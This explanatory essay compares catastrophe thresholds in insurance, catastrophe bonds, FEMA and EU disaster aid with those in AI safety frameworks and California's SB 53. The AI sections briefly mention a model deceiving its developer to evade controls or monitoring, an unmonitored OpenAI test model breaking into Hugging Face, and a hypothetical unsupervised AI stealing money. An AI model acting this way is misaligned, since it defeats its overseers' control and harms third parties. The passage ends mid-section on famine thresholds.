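# Catastrophe thresholds in insurance, bond markets and disaster agencies, and what AI safety frameworks can borrow from them

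## What a catastrophe threshold is

A catastrophe threshold is a written criterion that separates a catastrophe from a lesser event, in a document that treats the two differently. Insurers, investors in disaster bonds and government agencies have set such thresholds for decades because money or legal power depends on them. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have set their own, and legislators have begun to do the same.

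AI thresholds for catastrophe differ widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles the gravest risks from its models, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the developers of the largest models, sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic risk". According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chemical attack that killed or seriously injured 400 people with a model's expert help would far exceed California's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

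The two thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes. OpenAI says in a footnote that it set its threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards cover many smaller harms. California's threshold helps determine what developers must write about and report to the state, and a government that wants early warning has reason to set it low.

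### Four jobs

The simplest use of a threshold is to determine which events are counted as catastrophes. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the "critical safety incidents" it has reviewed, which include any harm caused when a catastrophic risk materializes. If the legislature changed the threshold, the same events would produce a different number of recorded catastrophes.

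Other thresholds determine when money is paid. In a catastrophe bond, investors lose some or all of their money to a sponsor (an insurer, company or government that wants protection) if a defined disaster occurs. The condition that makes the bond pay is called its trigger. The term also covers any other condition that makes a contract pay or a rule take effect.

A threshold can also give a government extra powers. Once it declares a disaster, for example, it may spend money and issue orders in ways it ordinarily may not. Such thresholds do not have to be numerical. The US disaster agency FEMA defines a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption", according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

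Finally, a threshold can stop someone from acting. OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Mistakes have different consequences in these jobs. Statisticians can recount. If a bond fails to pay, its sponsor is short of money, which is serious, but somebody can make up the shortfall later. If a threshold meant to stop a dangerous project is set too high, the project goes ahead, and correcting the threshold later does not undo the result.

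### Before the harm or after it

Insurance and disaster triggers mostly operate after the harm has occurred. After a hurricane comes ashore, for example, the parties argue about how severe it was and who pays. Exceptions include aid schemes that release money when a flood is forecast, but even those forecasters have a long record of earlier floods to work from.

A company that follows an AI safety policy has to act earlier, because the policy would already have failed if the company waited for the thousands of deaths in its own definition of severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. The framework is therefore aimed at harms that leave little or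 no time for repair once they begin and that have no loss record, so an insurer would call most of them unpriceable.

Developers work around the missing record with what the Frontier Model Forum calls an "if-then" structure. If a model shows a certain ability, which stands in for the harm, the company takes a certain step. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI based the finding on evaluations of the model, without needing a count of victims. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that the checkpoint should come even earlier,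 with developers required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

SB 53 applies both before and after harm occurs. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk", which is a judgement about the future, and large developers must publish how they assess it. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the incidents the law lists involve a death, an injury or some other harm that has already occurred. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

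The difference in timing limits what AI companies can copy from insurers. They can copy how a good contract defines its terms and specifies who applies them, but not the loss history that insurers use to judge whether a threshold is in a sensible place. An early trigger is also hard to evaluate afterwards. If a company halts a project and no disaster follows, it is hard to tell whether the halt prevented one.

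### The parts of a trigger

Whatever its job, a trigger has the same working parts, and a dispute or failure can usually be traced to one of them.

1. The measure is the quantity that decides the matter: deaths, dollars, wind speed, performance on a test. OpenAI's definition uses "economic damage", California's uses damage to or loss of property. A month of lost trade clearly belongs under the first and perhaps not under the second.
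2. The measurer is whoever establishes the facts. A catastrophe bond names a calculation agent, an independent party that decides from named data whether the event meets the condition. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.
3. The level is the point on the scale where the trigger operates. It may be a number, or a description such as "meaningful" help to a would-be attacker, which leaves the measurer much more room.
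4. The event definition fixes the time window and says what counts as one event. SB 53 requires a "single incident" without defining the phrase. Suppose an AI system, acting without human oversight, stole $1,000 from each of two million people over a year. The loss would be $2 billion, and lawyers could argue for a long time about how many incidents it came from.
5. Attribution ties the harm to a cause. Home insurers and their customers fight over whether wind or water destroyed a house. Under SB 53 the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the definition leaves out risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than such a model.
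6. The shape is either all-or-nothing or graded. Fifty casualties fall outside California's definition and 51 fall inside it. Many bonds pay by degrees between an attachment point, the loss at which cover starts, and an exhaustion point, the loss at which it has paid in full. If those points are $1 billion and $1.5 billion, a loss of $1.2 billion costs investors 40% of their money.
7. The consequence is what follows: a payout, a report within 15 days, a halt to development.
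8. Revision and dispute covers who may change the trigger and who may challenge a ruling on it.

The last part separates AI policies from contracts most clearly. A sponsor cannot change a bond's trigger alone once investors have bought the bond, but an AI developer can change its own policy and often does. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has had nine versions of its policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. SB 53 allows such changes, provided that a large developer publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The law's own figures are harder to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but this review does not have to include the definition of "catastrophic risk",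 so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion have no scheduled review.

### Frontier AI safety policies

A frontier AI safety policy, also called a safety framework, is a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical policy starts from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to a disaster. It then names the abilities a model would need to follow that path, and commits the company to test for them and to add security and safeguards if a model has them. Eight of the twelve policies also contain conditions for halting development.

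These documents began as voluntary promises. SB 53 now requires the larger developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to write one, publish it and comply with it. It is unclear how much such promises bind developers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks, with a median of 18%, and found them so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found newer frameworks more complete, though some still lacked quantitative thresholds.

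In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought its own framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. But OpenAI was still rating new models as High or Critical in November, as the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* show.

### Four kinds of AI threshold

AI policies and laws use the word "threshold" for several different quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute, capability and risk thresholds. A comparison with insurance also needs harm thresholds, which correspond to the severity half of the paper's risk thresholds.

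A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer can work out the figure early, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a specified AI ability that a company says requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could.

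A harm threshold is the minimum amount of harm that a policy or law calls severe or catastrophic. OpenAI, for example, sets its threshold at thousands of deaths. Such a threshold does not specify how likely the harm must be. It cannot by itself settle whether a company should release a model, because many technologies have some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster of that size.

A risk threshold limits likelihood and severity together. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues offer a template without setting values for X and Y: the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

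The four form a chain. Computing power is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. Each step towards risk measures something closer to what people care about, but less reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a system's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on for day-to-day decisions. In 2024 they found that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a disaster was possible and gave little attention to how likely it was.

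SB 53 alone contains most of the chain. A compute threshold determines which models the law covers, a harm threshold defines the catastrophe, and developers must describe the capability thresholds they use in between. For probability, the law uses the phrase "foreseeable and material" instead of a numerical limit.

### Basis risk and moral hazard

One problem with triggers is what insurers call basis risk, the chance that the payout will be larger or smaller than the loss. A farmer's policy might pay when a rain gauge 20 miles away records a drought. If rain falls on the gauge but misses the farm, the crop can die without a payout. The policy can also pay in a year when the farm does well, because the gauge stayed dry.

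A capability threshold has this problem because it uses capability as a stand-in for harm. A model may cross the threshold and never hurt anyone, and a model that its developer rates as less dangerous may do damage. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's report.

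Moral hazard is the tendency of a protected party to take less care, or to influence the outcome, because someone else pays. A factory owner with generous fire cover may put off repairing the sprinklers. A sponsor whose bond pays according to the sponsor's own losses may settle claims generously, since the investors bear the cost.

The sponsor of a bond gains when the trigger operates, so investors worry about inflated losses. AI developers have the opposite incentive, because a company that crosses its own threshold has to pay for safeguards or delay a product, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on the public. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Someone who audits an AI developer therefore has to look for danger that the company has played down or never tested for.

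## How insurers and catastrophe bonds define a trigger

Insurers in the United States mostly rely on Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk, to decide which events count as catastrophes. PCS and its predecessors have estimated disaster losses since 1949. When PCS expects an event to cause more than $25 million in insured damage and to affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers, it gives the event a serial number and starts to estimate the total loss. Verisk's guide *Everything You Need to Know about PCS* (March 2022) describes the method.

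PCS first assigned serial numbers to catastrophes so that insurers could set aside reserves, send out claims adjusters and label their records consistently. Investors and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) later began to write contracts that pay according to PCS's loss figures. Those contracts have their own triggers, often in the billions of dollars and much higher than the level at which PCS starts measuring losses, so a serial number alone seldom leads to a payment.

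### The $25 million level

The second half of the test excludes single expensive accidents. If one refinery explodes and one insurer pays $500 million, PCS can record the loss in a separate service for large individual losses, but it does not count the event as a catastrophe in its main US series. The 2022 guide gives no number for "significant". In a later interview, published by Artemis as *How PCS integrates Contributor, Verisk, and Public Data to define industry losses*, Harry White of PCS described three tests: an expected loss above $25 million, a significant number of claims, and a likely effect on the majority of the insurance market, which an outsider could at least check.

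PCS counts only insured losses, and it leaves out publicly owned property and the flood losses that the federal flood insurance programme covers. A storm that destroys a poor town where few households have insurance may therefore never get a serial number.

PCS raised its threshold for designating a catastrophe from $5 million to $25 million around the end of 1996. The Texas insurance department had used PCS's designations for its own catastrophe bulletins. Mah (1997) told insurers in *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0035-97* that the department had stopped issuing the bulletins because of the change and was looking for another method.

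The effect of the higher threshold is hard to see in the annual number of catastrophes. Claims Journal's *ISO* (2005) gives 41 events for 1996, 25 for 1997 and 37 for 1998. The count fell in 1997 because the year was quiet, with insured losses down by almost two-thirds, and it recovered in 1998 even though the higher threshold still applied.

PCS has kept the $25 million threshold ever since, while US consumer prices have roughly doubled, so the threshold has fallen by about half in real terms. Researchers who use the data have to correct for this. *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025) adjusts older losses for inflation and then keeps only those above $25 million, so that the early records match the recent ones.

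Claims Journal reported that PCS later made an exception for terrorism too, giving serial numbers to possible terrorist attacks that caused at least $5 million in insured losses. PCS chose that figure to match the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, because the US Treasury needed loss data to decide which attacks to certify under the act.

Outside the United States the levels vary enormously. These are the figures in the 2022 guide:

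| Territory | Insured loss at which PCS designates a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| United States | US$25 million |
| Canada | C$25 million |
| Mexico | MX$300 million |
| Turkey | TRY30 million |
| Latin America south of Mexico | US$500 million |
| Caribbean, outside US territories | US$2 billion |
| Japan | US$2 billion |
| Rest of the Asia-Pacific region | US$2.5 billion |

The Turkish figure was worth about $2 million at the time, less than a thousandth of the figure for Australia or Thailand. An undated Verisk page gives a lower figure of 10 million lira. Under this method, a $30 million hailstorm in Texas is a catastrophe but a $1.5 billion typhoon in Japan is not.

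The reason has more to do with measurement than with how much harm each society can bear. In the United States, PCS surveys the insurers themselves. For Japan, PCS wanted a service that took less of insurers' time, so it asks a panel of about 15 to 20 insurers, reinsurers, brokers and funds to estimate the total, then settles on a figure by expert judgement. The guide calls this "a subjective process". The method suits only very large events, and in 2022 PCS was looking for ways to lower the threshold.

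### From first estimate to final figure

PCS usually publishes a preliminary estimate about two weeks after a US catastrophe. It aims to get data from insurers that together collect at least 70% of the premiums in each affected state, then scales their losses up to the whole market. In the guide's invented example, insurers with 80% of the personal property market report $1 billion in losses, and PCS estimates $1.25 billion for the whole market.

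Scaling up reported losses by market share is less reliable for commercial property, because a few very large claims can make up much of the total. In the same example, companies with 58% of that market report $1.3 billion in losses. Scaling by market share would give $2.2 billion, but the estimate is $1.6 billion. The difference has to come from the staff's experience and judgement.

After a large event, PCS repeats its survey until two rounds in a row produce the same figure. In 2022, "large" meant a preliminary estimate above $250 million, and PCS planned to raise that threshold to $400 million the following year. PCS took four months to reach a final figure for Hurricane Irene. It took about 24 months for Hurricane Katrina, partly because adjusters could not reach some of the damage and partly because PCS waited for the outcome of class action lawsuits.

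The revisions can be big. For the 23 large catastrophes listed in Kerney's *Catastrophe Loss Development* (2011), the second survey raised the estimate by 35% on average, though a few extreme cases pull that figure up and the median increase was 18%. The only reduction in the list was 7.7%, for the World Trade Center attack. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, eight successive increases multiplied the first estimate by five, to $12.5 billion. A contract with a $10 billion trigger would not have paid until the sixth survey.

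A contract that relies on PCS therefore has to specify which estimate counts and how long the parties will wait for a higher one. The sponsor may lose a payout that the final figure would have justified if the wait is too short, but a long wait keeps investors from getting their money back for months or years after the bond was due to end.

### How many hours make one event

Reinsurance contracts often pay per event. The insurer keeps the first part of the loss from each event, and the reinsurer pays the next part up to a limit. To decide which claims belong to the same natural disaster, contracts usually use an hours clause, which sets the number of consecutive hours within which losses from the same cause count as one event. Contracts have commonly allowed 72 hours for a windstorm or earthquake and 168 hours for slower disasters such as floods. The insurer can usually choose when the period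 starts, as long as no two periods overlap.

How a contract defines a single event can greatly change the payout. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022) describes an imaginary coastal insurer that keeps the first $100 million of loss from an event and buys reinsurance for the next $700 million. Suppose a storm lasts five days and costs this insurer $240 million, of which $160 million falls within the worst 72 hours. If all five days count as one event, the reinsurance pays $140 million. Under a 72-hour clause, the storm counts as two events, of $160 million and $80 million. The insurer pays the first $100 million of each, so it recovers $60 million on the first and nothing on the second.

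With a much bigger storm, the insurer benefits instead from counting two events. Suppose the five days cost $1.5 billion, with $800 million in the worst 72 hours. As one event, the loss exhausts the layer and the insurer recovers $700 million. As two events, it could recover $700 million and then another $600 million, if the contract allows a second use of the layer. According to the Academy, traditional contracts typically allow this once, for an extra premium, while catastrophe bonds usually do not.

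So the same insurer would want a long window after a moderate storm and a short one after a severe storm. The two sides therefore have to agree on the number of hours before a storm, while neither knows whom it will favour. The clause also has to fit the event. Hours are a poor way to separate deliberate attacks, and after September 2001 the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers went to court over whether the two aircraft strikes were one event or two.

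Another way around the problem is to add up all the losses in a year. Braun and Kousky (2021), in *Catastrophe Bonds*, found that 47% of the bond market's outstanding volume covered single events and 53% covered annual totals. With an annual total, it matters less where one storm ends and the next begins, but investors can lose money on a run of moderate storms even if none was a catastrophe on its own. The market has since moved back towards single events, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market shifts further towards indemnity triggers and per-occurrence coverage* (2026).

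### The structure of a catastrophe bond

After Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, insurers could not buy enough reinsurance for the coast. This shortage led to the first catastrophe bonds in the mid-1990s, which let sponsors draw on the much larger pool of money that pension funds and other investors hold.

The sponsor first sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company with no employees that exists only for this transaction and can legally act as an insurer. The vehicle sells bonds to investors and puts the proceeds into a trust account as collateral, held in safe assets such as US Treasury bills. The sponsor pays the vehicle a premium, as it would pay a reinsurer. Investors receive a regular coupon, which consists of the interest on the collateral plus the premium. If an event meets the trigger, the sponsor receives some or all of the collateral. If no event does, the investors get their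 money back when the bonds mature, on average after three years.

The trust holds the full amount from the first day, so the sponsor does not have to worry that its debtor will be bankrupt after the disaster. Until 2008, investment banks often guaranteed the value of the collateral. Lehman Brothers was the guarantor for four bonds when it collapsed, and investors discovered that they were exposed to the risk of a bank failure as well as a disaster. The Academy reports that issuance recovered only after sponsors moved to safer collateral, such as funds that hold Treasury bills.

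By late November 2026, investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds, according to the running count in Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, and sponsors had issued $22 billion during the year. Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) puts the full-year record at $25.6 billion, set in 2025.

### Four kinds of trigger

An indemnity trigger depends on the sponsor's own losses. The sponsor adds up its claims from the event, and an independent reviewer checks them. The payout follows the loss closely, so the sponsor has little or no basis risk. Investors bear the moral hazard, and they cannot see much of the sponsor's business. An insurer may settle claims loosely or become less careful about which customers it accepts, as Braun and Kousky point out. Settlement is also slow, because claims take time to arrive and verify. The OECD's *Catastrophe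 bonds in Asia and the Pacific* gives two to three years, compared with about three months for the other trigger types.

With an industry-loss trigger, the bond pays when the whole market's loss from an event reaches a set amount. In the United States the figure usually comes from PCS. The sponsor has almost no influence over the industry's losses or the calculation. Braun and Kousky write that it has none, but a very large insurer's own reports feed the estimate. Even then, any exaggeration would be heavily diluted, and PCS can check some companies' figures against other sources. Here the sponsor bears the basis risk. If a hurricane hits the county where it has most of its customers, its own losses may be ruinous while the industry's total stays below the trigger. Contracts can reduce the mismatch by giving more weight to the regions where the sponsor does most business.

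The OECD's figure of three months looks optimistic for this type of trigger, given how long PCS took to finalize its loss estimate for Katrina. A contract can pay sooner by using an early estimate, but the parties must then accept any errors in it.

A parametric trigger uses a physical measurement, such as wind speed, earthquake magnitude or air pressure, taken at places the contract specifies, so it needs no loss figures. After Hurricane Sandy flooded the New York subway in 2012, the city's transit authority struggled to find insurance and in 2013 sponsored a $200 million bond. Its trigger was the height of the water at selected tidal gauges, chosen because their readings correlated well with flooding in the subway. Such readings are public and arrive almost at once, so parametric triggers settle the fastest of the four trigger types. However, a payout based on water levels in the harbour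 may not match the cost of damage to the tunnels. The sponsor bears that difference, which can be substantial.

Modelled-loss triggers fall between indemnity and parametric ones. A modelling firm feeds the measured features of the storm or earthquake into a computer model, along with data on the insured buildings, and estimates the loss. The estimate is available sooner than claims data and is usually closer to the sponsor's actual loss than one based on a single wind reading, but the sponsor takes the risk that the model is wrong. Braun and Kousky found that this type of trigger had almost disappeared by 2021.

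Some bonds combine types, for example an industry-loss trigger for windstorms and a parametric one for earthquakes.

For parametric and modelled-loss bonds, the main job of the calculation agent, often a catastrophe modelling firm, is to turn the data into a payout. After the sponsor gives notice of an event, the agent collects the readings from the source named in the contract, such as a national weather service, applies the formula and reports the result. Good contracts specify which stations count, how to round the figures, and what to do if a gauge breaks during the storm, so the agent has very little to decide.

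Of the four triggers, sponsors prefer indemnity. In 2018 indemnity triggers covered 60% of the outstanding market and industry-loss triggers 26%, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Q3 2018 Bermuda ILS Market Report* (2018). Partway through 2026, Artemis found that almost 78% of the amount issued that year had an indemnity trigger. The shares vary from quarter to quarter, and Reinsurance News reported that industry-loss triggers led in the third quarter of 2025. But over the years sponsors have moved towards indemnity because it pays for their actual loss, even though it is the slowest trigger and the most open to moral hazard. Modern European rules encourage this by giving an insurer full credit for an indemnity bond when calculating how much capital it must hold.

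### A worked example

Take a $200 million bond with an indemnity trigger. It attaches at $1 billion of loss and runs out at $1.5 billion. If L is the sponsor's loss from the event in billions of dollars, the share of the bond that investors lose is

payout share = min(1, max(0, (L − 1.0) / 0.5))

The max keeps the share at zero when the loss is under $1 billion, and the min keeps it at one when the loss is over $1.5 billion. Between those two points, the share rises linearly. A hurricane that costs the sponsor $1.2 billion is 40% of the way through that range, so investors lose 40% of $200 million, or $80 million. Each extra $10 million of loss within the range costs them another $4 million.

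The sponsor's loss is $200 million above the attachment point, but the bond pays only $80 million of that because it was designed to provide $200 million of cover across a $500 million range of losses. The sponsor needs reinsurance or its own funds for the rest.

If L were instead PCS's estimate of the industry's loss, investors' losses would depend heavily on when the estimate was read. An increase of 35%, the average revision Kerney found at the second survey, would take it from $1.2 billion to $1.62 billion, and investors would lose the whole $200 million.

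Now suppose the bond has an all-or-nothing parametric trigger. It pays in full if the storm's central pressure is 940 millibars or less when it crosses a specified stretch of coast, and otherwise pays nothing. (Lower pressure means a stronger storm.) The same hurricane causes the same $1.2 billion of damage but comes ashore at 943 millibars, so the sponsor gets nothing. If the reading had been 939, the sponsor would have received $200 million for the same loss, two and a half times as much as under the indemnity trigger.

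That result comes from two separate choices, to measure pressure instead of loss and to pay everything at a single point. A parametric bond can also pay in steps. Braun and Kousky give the example of one that pays 50% for a category 3 hurricane and 100% for category 4 or above. An indemnity bond can also be all-or-nothing.

### Expected loss and the coupon

Before they buy, investors want to know how much of their money they should expect to lose in an average year. The expected loss is the payout share averaged over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. For a bond that pays in a straight line between attachment point a and exhaustion point b, it comes to

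expected loss = (1 / (b − a)) × ∫ P(L > x) dx, with x running from a to b

The bond's expected annual loss is the average, across the covered range, of the chance that the sponsor's loss exceeds each point. Suppose the sponsor in the example has a 3% annual chance of losing more than $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing more than $1.5 billion, and that the chance falls steadily between the two. The average is 2%, or $4 million a year on a $200 million bond. For simplicity, this assumes at most one such event a year.

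An all-or-nothing bond with a 2% chance of paying out has the same expected loss as the graded bond, but investors in the graded bond would lose money more often and would usually lose only part of their investment.

A specialised modelling firm estimates these probabilities, because the worst disasters are too rare for anyone to derive them from historical records alone. The firm combines a scientific model of storms or earthquakes with data on the insured buildings and their policy terms to calculate how often the bond would pay and how much.

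Investors want a premium higher than the expected loss. If the collateral earns 4% and the sponsor's premium adds 5%, the coupon is 9%. The sponsor then pays $10 million a year for cover that returns $4 million a year on average, a multiple of 2.5. That may still be worthwhile, since the money comes when the sponsor needs it most. The margin compensates investors for the chance of losing everything at once and for the possibility that the model is wrong. *Best's Special Report* (2026), from the credit rating agency AM Best, found that these multiples were shrinking as the market grew.

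The parties can also start with the probability. According to the Academy, they often design a bond to resemble ordinary corporate debt of a certain credit rating. If companies with that rating have a 4% chance of defaulting, the parties set the trigger at a level that the model gives a 4% chance of being reached. The decision about how much risk investors will accept therefore determines the dollar figure or wind speed in the contract. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI developers work in the same order. Unlike AI developers, the parties to a bond can pay a modelling firm to translate a probability into a trigger, and investors lose money if the firm's estimate of the risk is too low.

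## How disaster agencies and governments define a catastrophe

Governments usually keep more discretion than the parties to a catastrophe bond do. Most of their disaster rules set a figure or some criteria but leave the decision to an official or a committee. Many governments also try to measure whether the people affected can cope, since the same flood can overwhelm one country and barely affect another. An insurance contract doesn't need such a measure.

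### The US major disaster declaration

The US federal government pays for most of the public repairs after a flood or tornado only if the president declares a major disaster. Under the Stafford Act, the main US law on disaster aid, the state's governor must request the declaration and find that an effective response is "beyond the capabilities of the State and the affected local governments" (U.S. Code, *Procedure for declaration*, 2021).

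The law gives no number for those capabilities. FEMA, which advises the president on each request, began using one informally in 1986. It chose $1 of damage per resident, which it thought was a reasonable share of personal income for a state to put towards a disaster. The sum was also close to 0.1% of states' general fund spending, according to FEMA's *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* (2020). The figure stayed at $1 until 1999 and has followed consumer prices since. It rose to $2.01 on October 1, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the official notices, *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026).

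FEMA calls this figure the statewide per capita indicator, and multiplies it by the state's population at the last ten-yearly census:

state's threshold = per capita indicator × census population

For a state of 10 million people, that comes to $20.1 million. FEMA compares this figure with the estimated cost of clearing debris, taking emergency measures and repairing public property such as roads, bridges and water systems. It subtracts from that cost whatever insurance covers, or should have covered if the law required a policy. Damage to private homes does not count towards the total, because FEMA assesses help for households separately.

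Federal aid jumps sharply at the threshold. With $20 million of eligible costs, the state in the example would fall just below it and would probably pay for everything itself. If the state had $20.2 million of eligible costs and received a declaration, the federal government would normally pay 75%, or about $15 million. This gives a state close to the threshold a strong incentive to look for more eligible damage.

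A second, much higher threshold applies to the worst disasters. For disasters declared this year, FEMA recommends raising the federal share from 75% to as much as 90% if federal spending reaches $189 per resident, or $1.89 billion in a state of 10 million (FEMA, 2026).

FEMA also will not recommend this kind of aid for less than $1 million of damage, a floor it set in 1999 and has never raised. At the time, the floor was higher than the per capita threshold for the least populous states. Inflation has since raised every state's threshold above the floor, which now matters only for small territories. Even Wyoming's threshold is about $1.2 million.

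A separate indicator applies to counties, currently $5.03 per resident. FEMA uses it when deciding which areas a declaration should cover (*Notice of Adjustment of Countywide Per Capita Impact Indicator*, 2025). A county of 200,000 people reaches it at about $1 million.

Under eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration*, FEMA also looks for extreme damage in a small area, which a statewide average can hide, and for other disasters in the past 12 months. It also considers what the state did beforehand to limit damage. Without that provision, a state with a strict building code could keep its losses just under the indicator and lose federal aid as a result.

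The factors for public repairs do not include deaths. The separate list for help to individuals includes casualties, listed fifth of six, but sets no numerical threshold for them. A heatwave that killed 200 people and damaged no public property would score zero on the per capita indicator.

### An indicator or a binding trigger

An indicator, the term FEMA uses, is only evidence for whoever makes the decision. It differs from a binding trigger, where the consequence follows if and only if the condition is met.

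Congress prevented FEMA's damage threshold from becoming a binding minimum. Since 1988, the Stafford Act has barred the government from denying aid to an area solely because a formula based on income or population excludes it (U.S. Code, *Limitation on use of sliding scales*). Reaching the threshold does not guarantee aid either, because the president may grant or refuse a request whatever FEMA recommends (Congressional Research Service, *Will Disaster-Stricken Communities Receive FEMA Aid?*, 2025). Illinois was refused aid after storms in August 2026 even though its $27.6 million of damage exceeded the $24.9 million threshold, according to Szalinski (2026), *Documents show state's disaster request met FEMA's threshold*.

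Of the 589 major disasters that presidents declared between 2005 and 2014, 494 (84%) had exceeded the indicator. FEMA takes this as a sign that reaching the indicator is closely tied to getting aid. But the figure covers only successful requests, so it doesn't show how many states exceeded the indicator and got no aid. The other 95 disasters were declared without exceeding it, so the indicator is not a binding trigger.

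A review council that President Trump set up proposed two changes in May 2026. One would raise the indicator from $1.94 to $2.99 to make up for the inflation that FEMA ignored before 1999, according to the American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change*. The other would base payments on measurements such as wind speed or flood depth and send the money within 30 days of a declaration, according to the National Association of Counties' *FEMA review council releases final report recommending sweeping changes*. The size of the payment would then be parametric, but the president would still decide whether to pay.

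### The EU Solidarity Fund

The European Union created its Solidarity Fund after floods in central Europe in 2002, to help governments with the cost of emergency work and repairs. Under Council Regulation 2012/2002, as amended in 2020, a natural disaster is "major" if the direct damage in a country exceeds either €3 billion in 2011 prices or 0.6% of gross national income. Passing one of the two is enough, so the lower one is what counts:

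country's threshold = min(€3 billion, 0.6% × gross national income)

Leaving aside inflation since 2011, the €3 billion threshold equals 0.6% of national income for a country with an income of €500 billion. A country with an income of €20 billion qualifies at €120 million of damage, and one with €200 billion qualifies at €1.2 billion. A country with €4 trillion qualifies at €3 billion, which is less than 0.1% of its income, but would need €24 billion under the percentage alone.

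So the threshold depends on capacity for small and medium-sized economies but is a fixed amount for the largest, which can most easily absorb the damage. This is hard to defend as a measure of need, but it makes it easier for the countries that contribute most to the EU budget to qualify for the fund. A mutual scheme that its main contributors could almost never use might not last long.

The regulation also covers regional disasters if the damage exceeds 1.5% of the region's GDP, or 1% in remote territories such as Réunion. This can help a rich country qualify when a flood devastates a single province. The 2020 amendment added major public health emergencies, with a threshold of €1.5 billion in 2011 prices or 0.3% of national income. This threshold applies to government spending on the response, since an epidemic doesn't damage buildings.

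The national government estimates the damage and must apply within 12 weeks of the first damage. For a drought or another slow disaster, which has no clear start date, the 12 weeks run from the authorities' first official action. The European Commission checks the estimate and proposes an amount, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve. A government that wants aid therefore supplies the figure that determines whether it qualifies, much as a sponsor does with an indemnity bond, and the Commission fills the role of the independent reviewer.

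The payment is fairly small. For a major disaster, the Commission normally proposes 2.5% of the damage up to the threshold and 6% of the damage above it. If a country with a €1.2 billion threshold suffers €2 billion of damage, it receives 2.5% of €1.2 billion plus 6% of €800 million, or €78 million. The country would get about €30 million for just crossing the threshold, and the aid rises gradually after that. It therefore gains less from exaggerating its damage than an American state close to its indicator does.

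### Famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a system that UN agencies, aid organisations and governments use to rank hunger on a scale of five phases. An area is in phase 5, Famine, when it reaches three levels together:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five suffer from acute malnutrition, which means that they are dangerously thin for their height;
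- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease. (For children under five, the level is four in 10,000.)

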